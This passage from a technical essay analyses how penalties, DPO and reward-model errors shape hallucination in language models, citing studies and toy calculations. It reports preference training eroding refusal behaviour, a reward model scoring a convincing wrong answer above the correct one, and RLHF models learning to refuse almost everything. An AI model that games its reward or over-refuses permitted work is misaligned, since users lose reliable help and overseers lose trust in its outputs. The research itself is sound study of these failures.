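This holds on average as well. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and training weights each answer's update by how often the policy samples it, a unit step changes the logits by

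$$\Delta z_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. With a reward of −1 for each false date and 0 for abstaining, the average in the original example is −0.9. The logit of "I don't know" rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the three false dates fall by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

An answer's logit therefore rises if its reward is above the average and falls if it is below, regardless of the reward's sign. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard algorithms often subtract the batch average explicitly. Training can thus raise a false answer's logit when the answers sampled alongside it get lower rewards.

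Fresh samples do not help with a falsehood that the reward model misses. Suppose it gives "15 June" the same reward of 0 as "I don't know" and penalizes only the other two dates. The average reward is then −0.4. Although the two answers have equal rewards, the logit of "15 June" rises by 0.2 and that of "I don't know" by only 0.04, because "15 June" is more probable. After one average step, the probability of "15 June" is 57.6% and that of "I don't know" has fallen to 9.8%.

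When a program can check every final answer, penalties alone can work very well. Zhu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using only the wrong answers that each model had just produced. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then solved 94.0% of the test problems in the MATH benchmark on a single attempt, compared with 93.9% after training with GRPO, a common algorithm that uses both right and wrong answers. They attribute this to the update rule above, because penalising a wrong step shifts probability to the alternatives that the model already favoured, and in mathematics these often include the right step. When a model doesn't know a person's birthday, nearly all the alternatives are false, and the only good one is to abstain.

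Probability can shift to "I don't know" only if the model sometimes gives that answer. The factor $p_i$ in the average update means that an answer with little probability gains slowly. If the model said "I don't know" once in a thousand answers instead of once in ten, the logit for that answer would rise about 90 times more slowly. Goldberg warns that a model may never abstain, which would leave nothing to reinforce. He suggests first showing the model some examples of abstention, then using reinforcement learning with a suitable reward for abstaining to teach it when to do so.

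### Where the penalty for drifting stops training

The penalty for moving away from the reference model determines where training would stop if it ran to the best possible policy. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right].$$

Consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

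Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

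Suppose the reference model spreads 90% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates and abstains the other 10% of the time. It is wrong 89.8% of the time and gives the true date 0.25% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.2, and a penalised date has a reward of −1 while every other response has a reward of 0, the penalty multiplies that date's weight by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, before rescaling.

| Dates penalised | False answers | "I don't know" | True date |
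|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 10.0% | 0.25% |
| 50 wrong dates | 88.3% | 11.4% | 0.28% |
| 182 wrong dates | 81.5% | 18.0% | 0.44% |
| 300 wrong dates | 61.4% | 37.7% | 0.93% |
| All 364 wrong dates | 5.6% | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| All 365 dates | 5.7% | 94.3% | 0.016% |

Penalising 50 wrong dates almost eliminates them, but the false rate falls by only 1.5 points. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the reference model, so the probabilities of abstaining and of each of the 315 other dates all rise by 14%. Those dates started with most of the probability, so they gain most of what the penalised dates lose. Even an infinite penalty on the 50 dates would leave the false rate at 88.3%. With 182 dates penalised (50% coverage), the model is still wrong more than four times out of five.

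Penalising every date works almost as well as penalising only the wrong ones, but it makes the right date about 16 times less likely. This matters little here because the model was guessing, but it would matter for a birthday the model knows. If the model gave Einstein's birthday correctly 90% of the time and abstained otherwise, the same penalty would reduce its correct answers to 5.7%.

The outcome depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$, which pulls the model more strongly towards the reference model, weakens every penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a reward of −1 on all 365 dates would lower the false rate only to 76.6%.

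These figures assume that training reaches the optimum and that the reward separates the 50 dates cleanly from the rest. A real network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a penalty on 50 dates would also affect the other 315. These side effects could help if the network learns not to guess dates, but they can also do harm.

### When the winning answer loses probability

In the toy model, a DPO update on a preference pair is harmless. The step towards the winner lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, and the step away from the loser raises them by the same amounts. These effects cancel, so only the logits of the winner and the loser change. If "I don't know" is preferred to "3 July", a step that moves each of their logits by 1 raises the probability of abstaining from 10% to 28%, while the probability of "15 June" barely changes.

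In real models, however, several teams have found that both answers in a pair tend to lose probability during DPO. One reason is that the model predicts each answer one token at a time. At the first token, the upward and downward pushes apply in the same context and partly cancel. After that, the contexts differ, because the model is predicting "June" after "15" in one answer and "don't" after "I" in the other. The push against "June" has no matching upward push in its context, so it can move probability towards whichever token was already most likely there.

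Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked other answers, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, answers to unrelated questions, and random text. During DPO, the preferred answers became more likely relative to the rejected ones, as intended, but after a while almost every answer they tracked was becoming less likely, including the preferred ones.

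To find which tokens had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in a preferred answer. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary imitation had raised the log-probability of the demonstrated answers more slowly, from −130 to −90. The model was assigning more probability to its most likely continuations, which need not resemble the preferred answer. Ren and Sutherland link this to the tendency of some trained models to repeat phrases. They didn't check whether these continuations were true, so the experiment shows how DPO could make a false answer more likely, but not how often it does.

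DPO's usual data make squeezing worse. The pairs often come from people or other models, so the rejected answer may be one the model would almost never give, like "7 September" in the toy example. The loss pushes less on pairs that the model already separates well, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that in vision-language models this reduction is often too small for "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model easily distinguishes from the preferred ones.

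The problem can occur even when answers are a single token long. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They found that training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which they call likelihood displacement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement can also be benign. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

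The toy model doesn't show this because its logits are independent. In a real network, each token has a fixed-length vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with another vector representing the text so far. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. This raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point in that direction, even if those tokens appear in neither answer.

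Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose each token's vector is a single number measuring agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The preference moves the text's number by −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, towards agreement. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 0.5, while "No" falls by 0.5 and "Never" falls by 0.75. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, even though both fall relative to "Yes".

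Razin and colleagues then showed that this can undo safety training. They sampled two answers from a model for each unsafe prompt. When one answer refused and the other complied, they always marked the refusal as better. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

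The mechanism suggests a similar risk for factual questions, although admitting ignorance is different from refusing an unsafe request. Training a model to prefer one wording of "I don't know" over another could make it more likely to answer with a date, and training it to prefer one false date over another could make it less likely to abstain. Razin and colleagues did not test either case, but they trained separately on prompts with two refusals and on prompts with two harmful answers, and refusal rates dropped both times.

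Razin and colleagues found subsets of preference pairs on which DPO made the preferred answers more likely, so a fall in their probability isn't inevitable. Some theorists think it is, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument for this view based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is minus a divergence, so it falls below zero as soon as the policy changes at all. The argument holds for typical answers of the reference model, but the preferred answers in a dataset needn't be typical.

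### Repairs for preference training

The experiments on similar answers suggest choosing pairs whose answers differ more. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the vectors that represent the text before each token. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the winning answer and $H^-$ the sum over the losing one, their score is

$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2,$$

and a higher score means more similar answers. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, winners lost more probability the higher the group's score was. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict the loss.

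DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them when it was trained on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding an imitation term for the winning answer also prevented the drop without discarding data, though it raised refusals less. Both fixes are consistent with the toy model, in which the most useful pair contrasts a falsehood with "I don't know" and a direct push towards abstention is stronger than a push against one date.

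Ren and Sutherland trained the model to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely, so penalising them has a weaker squeezing effect. Before DPO, judges preferred this model's answers slightly less often than those of a model trained only on the preferred answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. The judges compared general quality. On factual questions, the method would first teach the model false answers, including ones it would never have given, and then rely on DPO to remove them.

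Sampling the rejected answers from the current policy avoids that step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the better results of on-policy DPO to this, since answers a model has just produced tend to be likely under that model. But Razin and colleagues also sampled both answers from the model they were about to train, and refusals still fell sharply. Their result shows that using likely answers doesn't prevent this drop if the two answers in a pair are too similar. It doesn't show what would happen with fresh samples at every step, because their pairs were fixed before training began.

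Other fixes change the training algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* weakens the updates that lower the rejected answer's probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon and traces it to negative updates that grow fastest where the loss has the highest curvature. To counter this, it uses an existing optimisation method that penalises such curvature.

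Weakening the penalty too much could hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO update and found that the positive half contributed most to the desired behaviour on examples like those in training. On unfamiliar examples, the negative half hindered that behaviour early in training but contributed to it later. Penalties may therefore help DPO generalise better than imitation does.

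### One score for a long answer

Even a correct penalty can make true statements less likely when one score covers an answer with several claims. In the training that Zhu and colleagues studied, every token in an answer received the same reward. If a biography has 19 true claims and one false one, a low score lowers the probability of each of the 20.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each independently true 90% of the time, and scores +1 if every claim is true and −1 otherwise. Then 12% of answers score +1. The rest contain 17.7 true claims and 2.3 false ones on average, so the penalty falls on almost eight true claims for every false one.

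Over many samples, training can still separate true claims from false ones. An answer with the true version of a given claim passes only when the other 19 claims are also true, which happens 13.5% of the time, so its average score is −0.73. An answer with the false version always scores −1, a difference of only 0.27. If each claim had its own score of +1 or −1, the difference would be 2, more than seven times as large. A single score also favours short answers, even when their claims are no more accurate, because an answer with five such claims would pass 59% of the time.

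According to The Decoder, Schulman also said in his talk that long answers usually mix correct and incorrect information, in extreme cases with a single error in 100 lines of code. He noted that a reward model trained on rankings gives no useful signal of how much better one answer is than another. The gap between two scores therefore does not show how many errors the lower-scoring answer contains.

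Token-level scores are meant to penalise the error itself. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, uses a text generator as the reward model, trained to turn a rejected answer into the preferred one and to reproduce a preferred answer unchanged. Suppose the policy writes "He was born in June and studies algorithms", and the reward model rewrites this as "He was born in autumn and studies algorithms". Each token before the first difference scores +1. From there on, a token scores −1 if the reward model would have generated a different one at that point, and 0 if it would have generated the same one. "June" therefore scores −1, and the true statement that he studies algorithms scores 0.

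On safety dialogues, they compared token-level scores with ordinary RLHF, which gives each answer a single score. The policies trained with ordinary RLHF learned to refuse almost everything. A 2-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57 with ordinary RLHF, but only to −4.14 with token-level scores. A GPT-4 judge rated the model's answers safer than the original model's 88% of the time with token-level scores, and 59% of the time with ordinary RLHF.

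Some of the gain came from the new reward model rather than the finer scores. Zhou and colleagues checked this by adding up the token scores and giving the policy only the total. In dialogue summarization, the policy trained on the total won 80% of comparisons with the original model, nearly as many as the 83% won with separate scores. In the safety dialogues, training on the total left helpfulness at −9.16, so the separate scores made most of the difference.

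None of these tests measured hallucination. The method also depends on a reward model that can write the correct version. If that model can't produce Kalai's correct birthday either, it may replace "June" with another false month, or leave "June" unchanged and reward it. Locating the claim then helps little without a way to check it against outside evidence.

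## Experiments that vary negative examples or reward errors

The toy models show how missed errors and badly aimed penalties could make false answers more common, but not how much either contributes to hallucination in practice. A convincing experiment would change only the negative examples, or only the errors that the reward model misses, and then count the false statements in the trained model's output. Few studies do both. Some change several parts of training at once, and others test the model on multiple-choice questions or mathematics.

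### What feedback added to InstructGPT

In the best-known early figures, made-up content fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT, but the two models differ in both demonstrations and feedback. A third model, trained only to imitate the demonstrations, helps separate the two effects. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gave hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the imitation-only model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, slightly below the 21% in the InstructGPT paper. On tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text, imitation therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and the feedback stage reversed part of it.

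The results differ on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite answers based on common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues tried a plain prompt and a cautious one, which told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The table lists their results for the largest models alongside OpenAI's hallucination rates, which combine all model sizes.

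| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content, answer in the supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| False answers on TruthfulQA, plain prompt | 71.6% | 48.5% | 28.8% |
| False answers on TruthfulQA, cautious prompt | 56.2% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

With the plain prompt, InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the imitation-only model. With the cautious prompt, InstructGPT gave more, largely because the imitation-only model gave true but uninformative answers 65% of the time, compared with 30% for InstructGPT.

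This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback either. While training InstructGPT on the reward model's scores, Ouyang and colleagues also kept training it on some of GPT-3's original training text, to preserve its other abilities. A version trained without that text gave false answers to 5.6% of questions with the cautious prompt, compared with 39.0% for InstructGPT. Including the text, which has nothing to do with negative examples, therefore changed the rate of false answers more than the whole feedback stage did.

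Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. When they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several reasons, including that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. They suggested that collecting more prompts with false premises could greatly reduce the problem. They also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, perhaps because raters had followed instructions to reward humility and the reward model had applied that preference too widely. Both explanations are plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't test either by changing the data and training again.

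Later observations are mixed too. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the standard process of imitation followed by reinforcement learning often led models to state more false facts.

### Adding wrong answers to a multiple-choice test

Hamdan and Yuret designed an experiment in which they could change the number of wrong answers without touching the right ones. Their system, Likra, short for likelihood ratio, has two parts, which they call heads. Each is a small set of extra weights attached to the same base model. The positive head learns to imitate correct answers to a set of questions, and the negative head learns to imitate incorrect ones. To choose among the options for a new question $q$, Likra gives each answer $a$ the score

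$$\log p^{+}(a \mid q) - \log p^{-}(a \mid q),$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities from the positive and negative heads. It picks the answer with the highest score.

One of the school science questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is "table salt", and "salt water" is a tempting wrong one. Suppose the positive head gives the two answers log-probabilities of −1.1 and −1.0, so it would choose "salt water" on its own. If the negative head gives them −1.2 and −0.6, subtracting these leaves scores of 0.1 and −0.4, and Likra chooses "table salt". The negative head helps because it has learned which answers sound right but are wrong.

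The researchers tested three models on this science benchmark, called ARC-Challenge, and on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | ARC: untrained | ARC: imitation | ARC: Likra | HellaSwag: untrained | HellaSwag: imitation | HellaSwag: Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
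| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

"Untrained" here means without further training on the benchmark. Adding the negative head cut Mistral-7B's share of wrong choices on ARC from 34% to 19%.

Each doubling of the number of correct examples raised the imitation model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, whereas Likra's accuracy jumped after a few hundred examples. Going from 64 to 128 negative examples, which took eight more training updates, added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that in this range, one more negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example.

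Likra barely needed the positive examples. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the original base model, the learning curve had a similar jump and still ended far above the curve for imitation. They also varied the weight of the negative head's score, and accuracy peaked when the two heads had about equal weight.

Another experiment varied the kind of wrong answer. Near misses were wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water" for the question about compounds. Irrelevant answers, such as "reduce the energy requirements", came from other science questions. Unrelated answers, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different benchmark. Near misses helped most, but even with unrelated answers Likra reached 70%, compared with 66% for imitation alone.

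To see why, Hamdan and Yuret measured how each head changed the probabilities of answers to new questions. The positive head made irrelevant answers less likely but hardly affected the most plausible wrong answer. The negative head made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct answers less likely, although it had never seen a correct answer in this training. Likra subtracts the negative head's score, so the scores of plausible wrong answers fall the most.

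A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for more than a thousand new questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and that the negative examples brought it out. The result with unrelated answers suggests that a simpler effect may also contribute. Some phrases are likely under any language model because they are common, and subtracting one model's score from another's removes part of that advantage. This would help the model choose among options without teaching it anything about truth.

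A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so the negative head may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. That objection doesn't apply to the school science questions, where the gains were also large.

The experiment is a well-controlled test of what negative examples contribute, because the positive head stays the same while the wrong answers change. But it only measures whether the system can recognize the correct answer, since one of the options is always correct and the system never has to write an answer or decide whether to abstain. Likra's two heads also make it hard to generate text with, and Hamdan and Yuret suggest using it to check answers instead. The negative head doesn't work like a penalty in reinforcement learning, because it learns to produce wrong answers and a separate calculation then subtracts its score. If the base model never learned Kalai's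 birthday, negative examples can't bring it out.

### Convincing mistakes in mathematics

A follow-up, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026), used near misses to train a model that writes its own answers. The researchers trained a model to produce mathematical solutions that look right but end in the wrong answer. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses for a high score from a reward model and for coherent reasoning. A solution with the right answer could earn only the coherence bonus, and a badly formatted one earned −1.

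They then used DPO to train three other models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each pair had a correct solution by the model in training as the winning answer and one of the convincing mistakes as the losing answer. For comparison, they repeated the training with ordinary wrong solutions as the losing answers. Across seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, only training with the convincing mistakes raised all three models' average scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gain over reinforcement learning alone was 2.03%.

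This supports the finding that models learn more from near misses than from obvious errors, though the gain is much smaller than Likra's. It does not necessarily conflict with the experiments by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO on similar answers made models refuse fewer unsafe requests, because most of those pairs contained two acceptable refusals. Di and colleagues paired a right answer with a wrong one, so the difference between the two carried useful information.

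The study also gives an example of over-optimisation in a real reward model. The reward model had picked the better solution in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs. But in one published case, it scored a convincing wrong solution at 3.34, above the correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13. The model that wrote the convincing solution had been trained to raise this score.

### Training on penalties alone

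Zhu and colleagues also compared their penalty-only training, in which the model learns only from its wrong answers, with training in which it learns only from its correct ones. Both versions started from the same model, used the same 7,500 mathematics problems and automatic checker, and sampled eight answers to each problem. The researchers then counted how many new problems each version solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH benchmark.

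| Training signal | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Both (proximal policy optimisation) | 76.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct answers given a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% |

Penalties alone raised accuracy on the first attempt by 12.5 points, slightly more than rewards alone. The difference was larger with many attempts. Rewarding correct answers concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found, so with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Penalising wrong answers kept probability spread over more alternatives. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, did not improve when trained on correct answers alone, but penalties raised its performance to the level it reaches when allowed to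 reason at length before answering.

Penalties alone helped at first, but performance fell noticeably after several hundred updates. The version that gave correct answers a tenth of the weight did not have this problem, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that long training may need some positive signal. They studied only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, and note that models with less prior knowledge may respond differently.

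The comparison isolates the effect of penalties well, but there are several reasons to doubt that it carries over to facts. Mathematical methods recur across problems. A model that learns to avoid a mistaken step in one problem can avoid it in another, and before this training Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve almost every test problem within 256 attempts. Birthdays don't work like this. If a model guesses an unknown birthday at random, 256 attempts will include the true date about half the time, since

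$$1 - \left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{256} \approx 50\%.$$

Yet the only lesson that transfers to the next person is to guess less often.

The checker in these experiments would not teach that lesson, because it gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else, so "I don't know" would receive the same penalty as a false date. Varied answers are also less useful for factual questions. They help someone who can try 256 solutions and check each one, but a chatbot's user usually sees one answer and may be unable to check it.

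Finally, a program can compare every final answer with the known solution, while a reward model misses some errors. A reward model's score also has no fixed boundary between right and wrong, and Zhu and colleagues note that subtracting the batch average can turn a positive score negative, or the reverse. They limited their analysis to checkable answers partly for this reason. The experiment therefore shows what penalties can do when the checker catches every error, which is usually not possible with factual questions.

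### Learning from forbidden text

Penalties can also teach a model the text they are meant to suppress. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed this with random passwords in Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so a model with no information about the password would give each correct token a probability of 1/26.

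Roger first trained the model to produce random passwords after the word "regular". He then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords very unlikely in that context, showing each of them 60 times. Finally, he trained the model to produce 95% of these passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the penalties after "regular". The model saw the other 5% only as rejected answers.

After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those remaining passwords an average of 13% more probability than chance at the point in training where the effect was largest. The effect appeared consistently across eight runs. The model had stored information about the passwords in order to avoid them, and the last stage taught it to use that information in another context.

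The effect is small. A 13% increase per token over 16 tokens makes a whole password about seven times as likely as chance, but that is still only about one in $6 \times 10^{21}$. To get this result, Roger had to use the two prefixes, freeze half of the network during the penalty stage and keep the share of passwords seen only as losing answers below 25%. Even then, the effect appeared in only some of the Pythia models he tried.

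The experiment shows that a model can reproduce text it has seen only with a penalty. It doesn't measure hallucination, and nothing in ordinary preference training closely resembles its last stage. Training on a long list of labelled falsehoods could in principle teach a model some of them, but there is little evidence that this is a common cause of false answers.

### Changing the direction of a reward model's errors

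Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether missed errors cause hallucination, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the idea that a model has to guess blindly when a question lies outside its knowledge. During further training on such questions, it learns which single response, or mix of responses, does best on them overall. It then answers new unfamiliar questions the same way.

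They first tested this by imitation training on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. To identify questions unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, they sampled 12 answers to each and counted the wrong ones. They trained one copy of the model on the true answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as new questions became less familiar. They trained a second copy on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and true answers for the rest. As new questions became less familiar, this copy increasingly abstained instead. A third copy was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned to random questions. It abstained as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the effect depended on which questions had that label, not only on how many.

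Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. On questions with four options, a random guess earns an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (-3) = -1.75.$$

When abstaining also carried a 3-point penalty, guessing was the better choice, and the models guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining carried no penalty, they abstained more.

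Reward models also guess blindly about unfamiliar questions, and their training data can determine which way they err. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, using an even mix of correct and incorrect answers to familiar questions. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, the reward model learned to approve any answer to such questions, including false ones. When they were all incorrect, it learned to reject any answer, including true ones.

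A reward model should do more harm by overestimating how likely claims are to be true than by underestimating it. Suppose it scores a biography by adding 2 points for each claim it judges true and subtracting 3 for each it judges false. A claim with probability $p$ of being true is worth $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average, so a policy gains by including it only if $p$ is above 60%. A guess that is true 30% of the time should lose 1.5 points on average. If the reward model treats such guesses as 80% likely to be true, each one adds a point instead, and training encourages the policy to make more of them. If the reward model underestimates how likely claims are to be true, the policy only leaves out some details.

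To test this, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write one-sentence biographies and plot summaries of books and films. For each task, they trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B, each on 10,000 labelled examples. The "standard" reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, a more capable model. Those answers included true claims that Llama 2 could not recognise, so the reward model learned to give high scores to unfamiliar material. The "conservative" reward model learned from Llama 2's own answers. Most of Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar subjects were false, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores.

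The labels in both cases came from FActScore, an automated tool that splits an answer into separate facts and checks them against retrieved text. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so the reward models scored them instead. On new answers about unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model gave scores far above the true ones, while the conservative model did not.

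Kang and colleagues then trained one policy with each reward model. Both started from the same imitation-trained model, with identical prompts and other training settings. An earlier version of the paper, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), gives the average share of facts that were true in each policy's answers.

| Task | Imitation only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
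|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The share of false facts fell from 47% to 36% in biographies and from 46% to 20% in plot summaries when only the reward model changed. The two policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one didn't lower its share of false facts just by stating fewer facts of both kinds. If these averages describe a typical answer, the number of false facts per true fact fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 in biographies and about 0.25 in plot summaries.

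In the published examples, the policy trained with the conservative reward model left out invented details that the imitation-only model produced. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the imitation-only model produced a description of a nonexistent character, a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative policy described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets. For *The Whales of August*, the imitation-only model placed two elderly sisters in an invented town in Maine, and the conservative policy left out the town.

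This is good evidence that overestimated scores cause false statements in free writing. But even the standard reward model improved on imitation, so a reward model that misses many errors can still help somewhat. The direction of the errors also may not explain the whole difference, because the conservative reward model learned from answers much like those it would later score and so may have been more accurate in general. A cleaner test would keep the same answers and change only the labels on unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues did something close to this in their experiments on what reward models predict, but did not train policies with those models.

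The experiments used FActScore both to supply the labels and to measure the final results, so any false claim it scores as true would go unnoticed in both places, though this applies equally to the two policies. They tested one rather old 7-billion-parameter model on two narrow tasks. Kang and colleagues also note that their account best fits entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are only partly unfamiliar.

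Malik and colleagues advise building a reward model from the same lineage as the policy, which risks both models lacking the same facts. Here that shared gap was useful, because the reward model learned from an outside source's labels that claims unfamiliar to it were usually false. If the labels came from raters who approve confident claims they can't check, the same procedure could teach it that such claims are usually true. The conservative reward model still can't distinguish unfamiliar true claims from unfamiliar false ones, and it reduces hallucination by discouraging both.

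## Rewards that check claims against evidence

Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model gives low scores to unfamiliar claims, whether they are true or false. To separate the two, a reward needs information from outside the model. A fact-checked reward gets it by comparing each claim in an answer with evidence, such as web pages, so it doesn't depend on a rater having seen a particular falsehood before.

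### Turning ten claims into a score

Most checkers for long answers use a language model to split the answer into claims that each state one fact, leaving out text that nobody could verify, such as greetings. They then use a search tool to retrieve evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. VeriScore, a widely used checker, searches the web, whereas earlier tools such as FActScore relied on Wikipedia.

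Suppose a policy writes a biography with 10 claims, and the checker finds support for eight. The precision of the answer, meaning the share of its claims that have support, is 80%. Precision alone makes a poor reward, because a biography with a single true claim has a precision of 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined it with two other terms. If an answer has $T$ claims and $F$ of them have support, its reward is

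$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the untrained model's answer to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term discourages false claims. It is 8/11, or 0.73, for the biography, and would rise to 8/9, or 0.89, if the policy left out the two unsupported claims. The second term rewards detail, to keep the policy from raising its precision by saying very little. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds 0.02. If $\mu = 0.1$ and the judge prefers the biography, the third term adds 0.1, which brings the total to 0.85.

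The third term is there to keep answers relevant. A model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very well on the first two terms. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an early experiment, when they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

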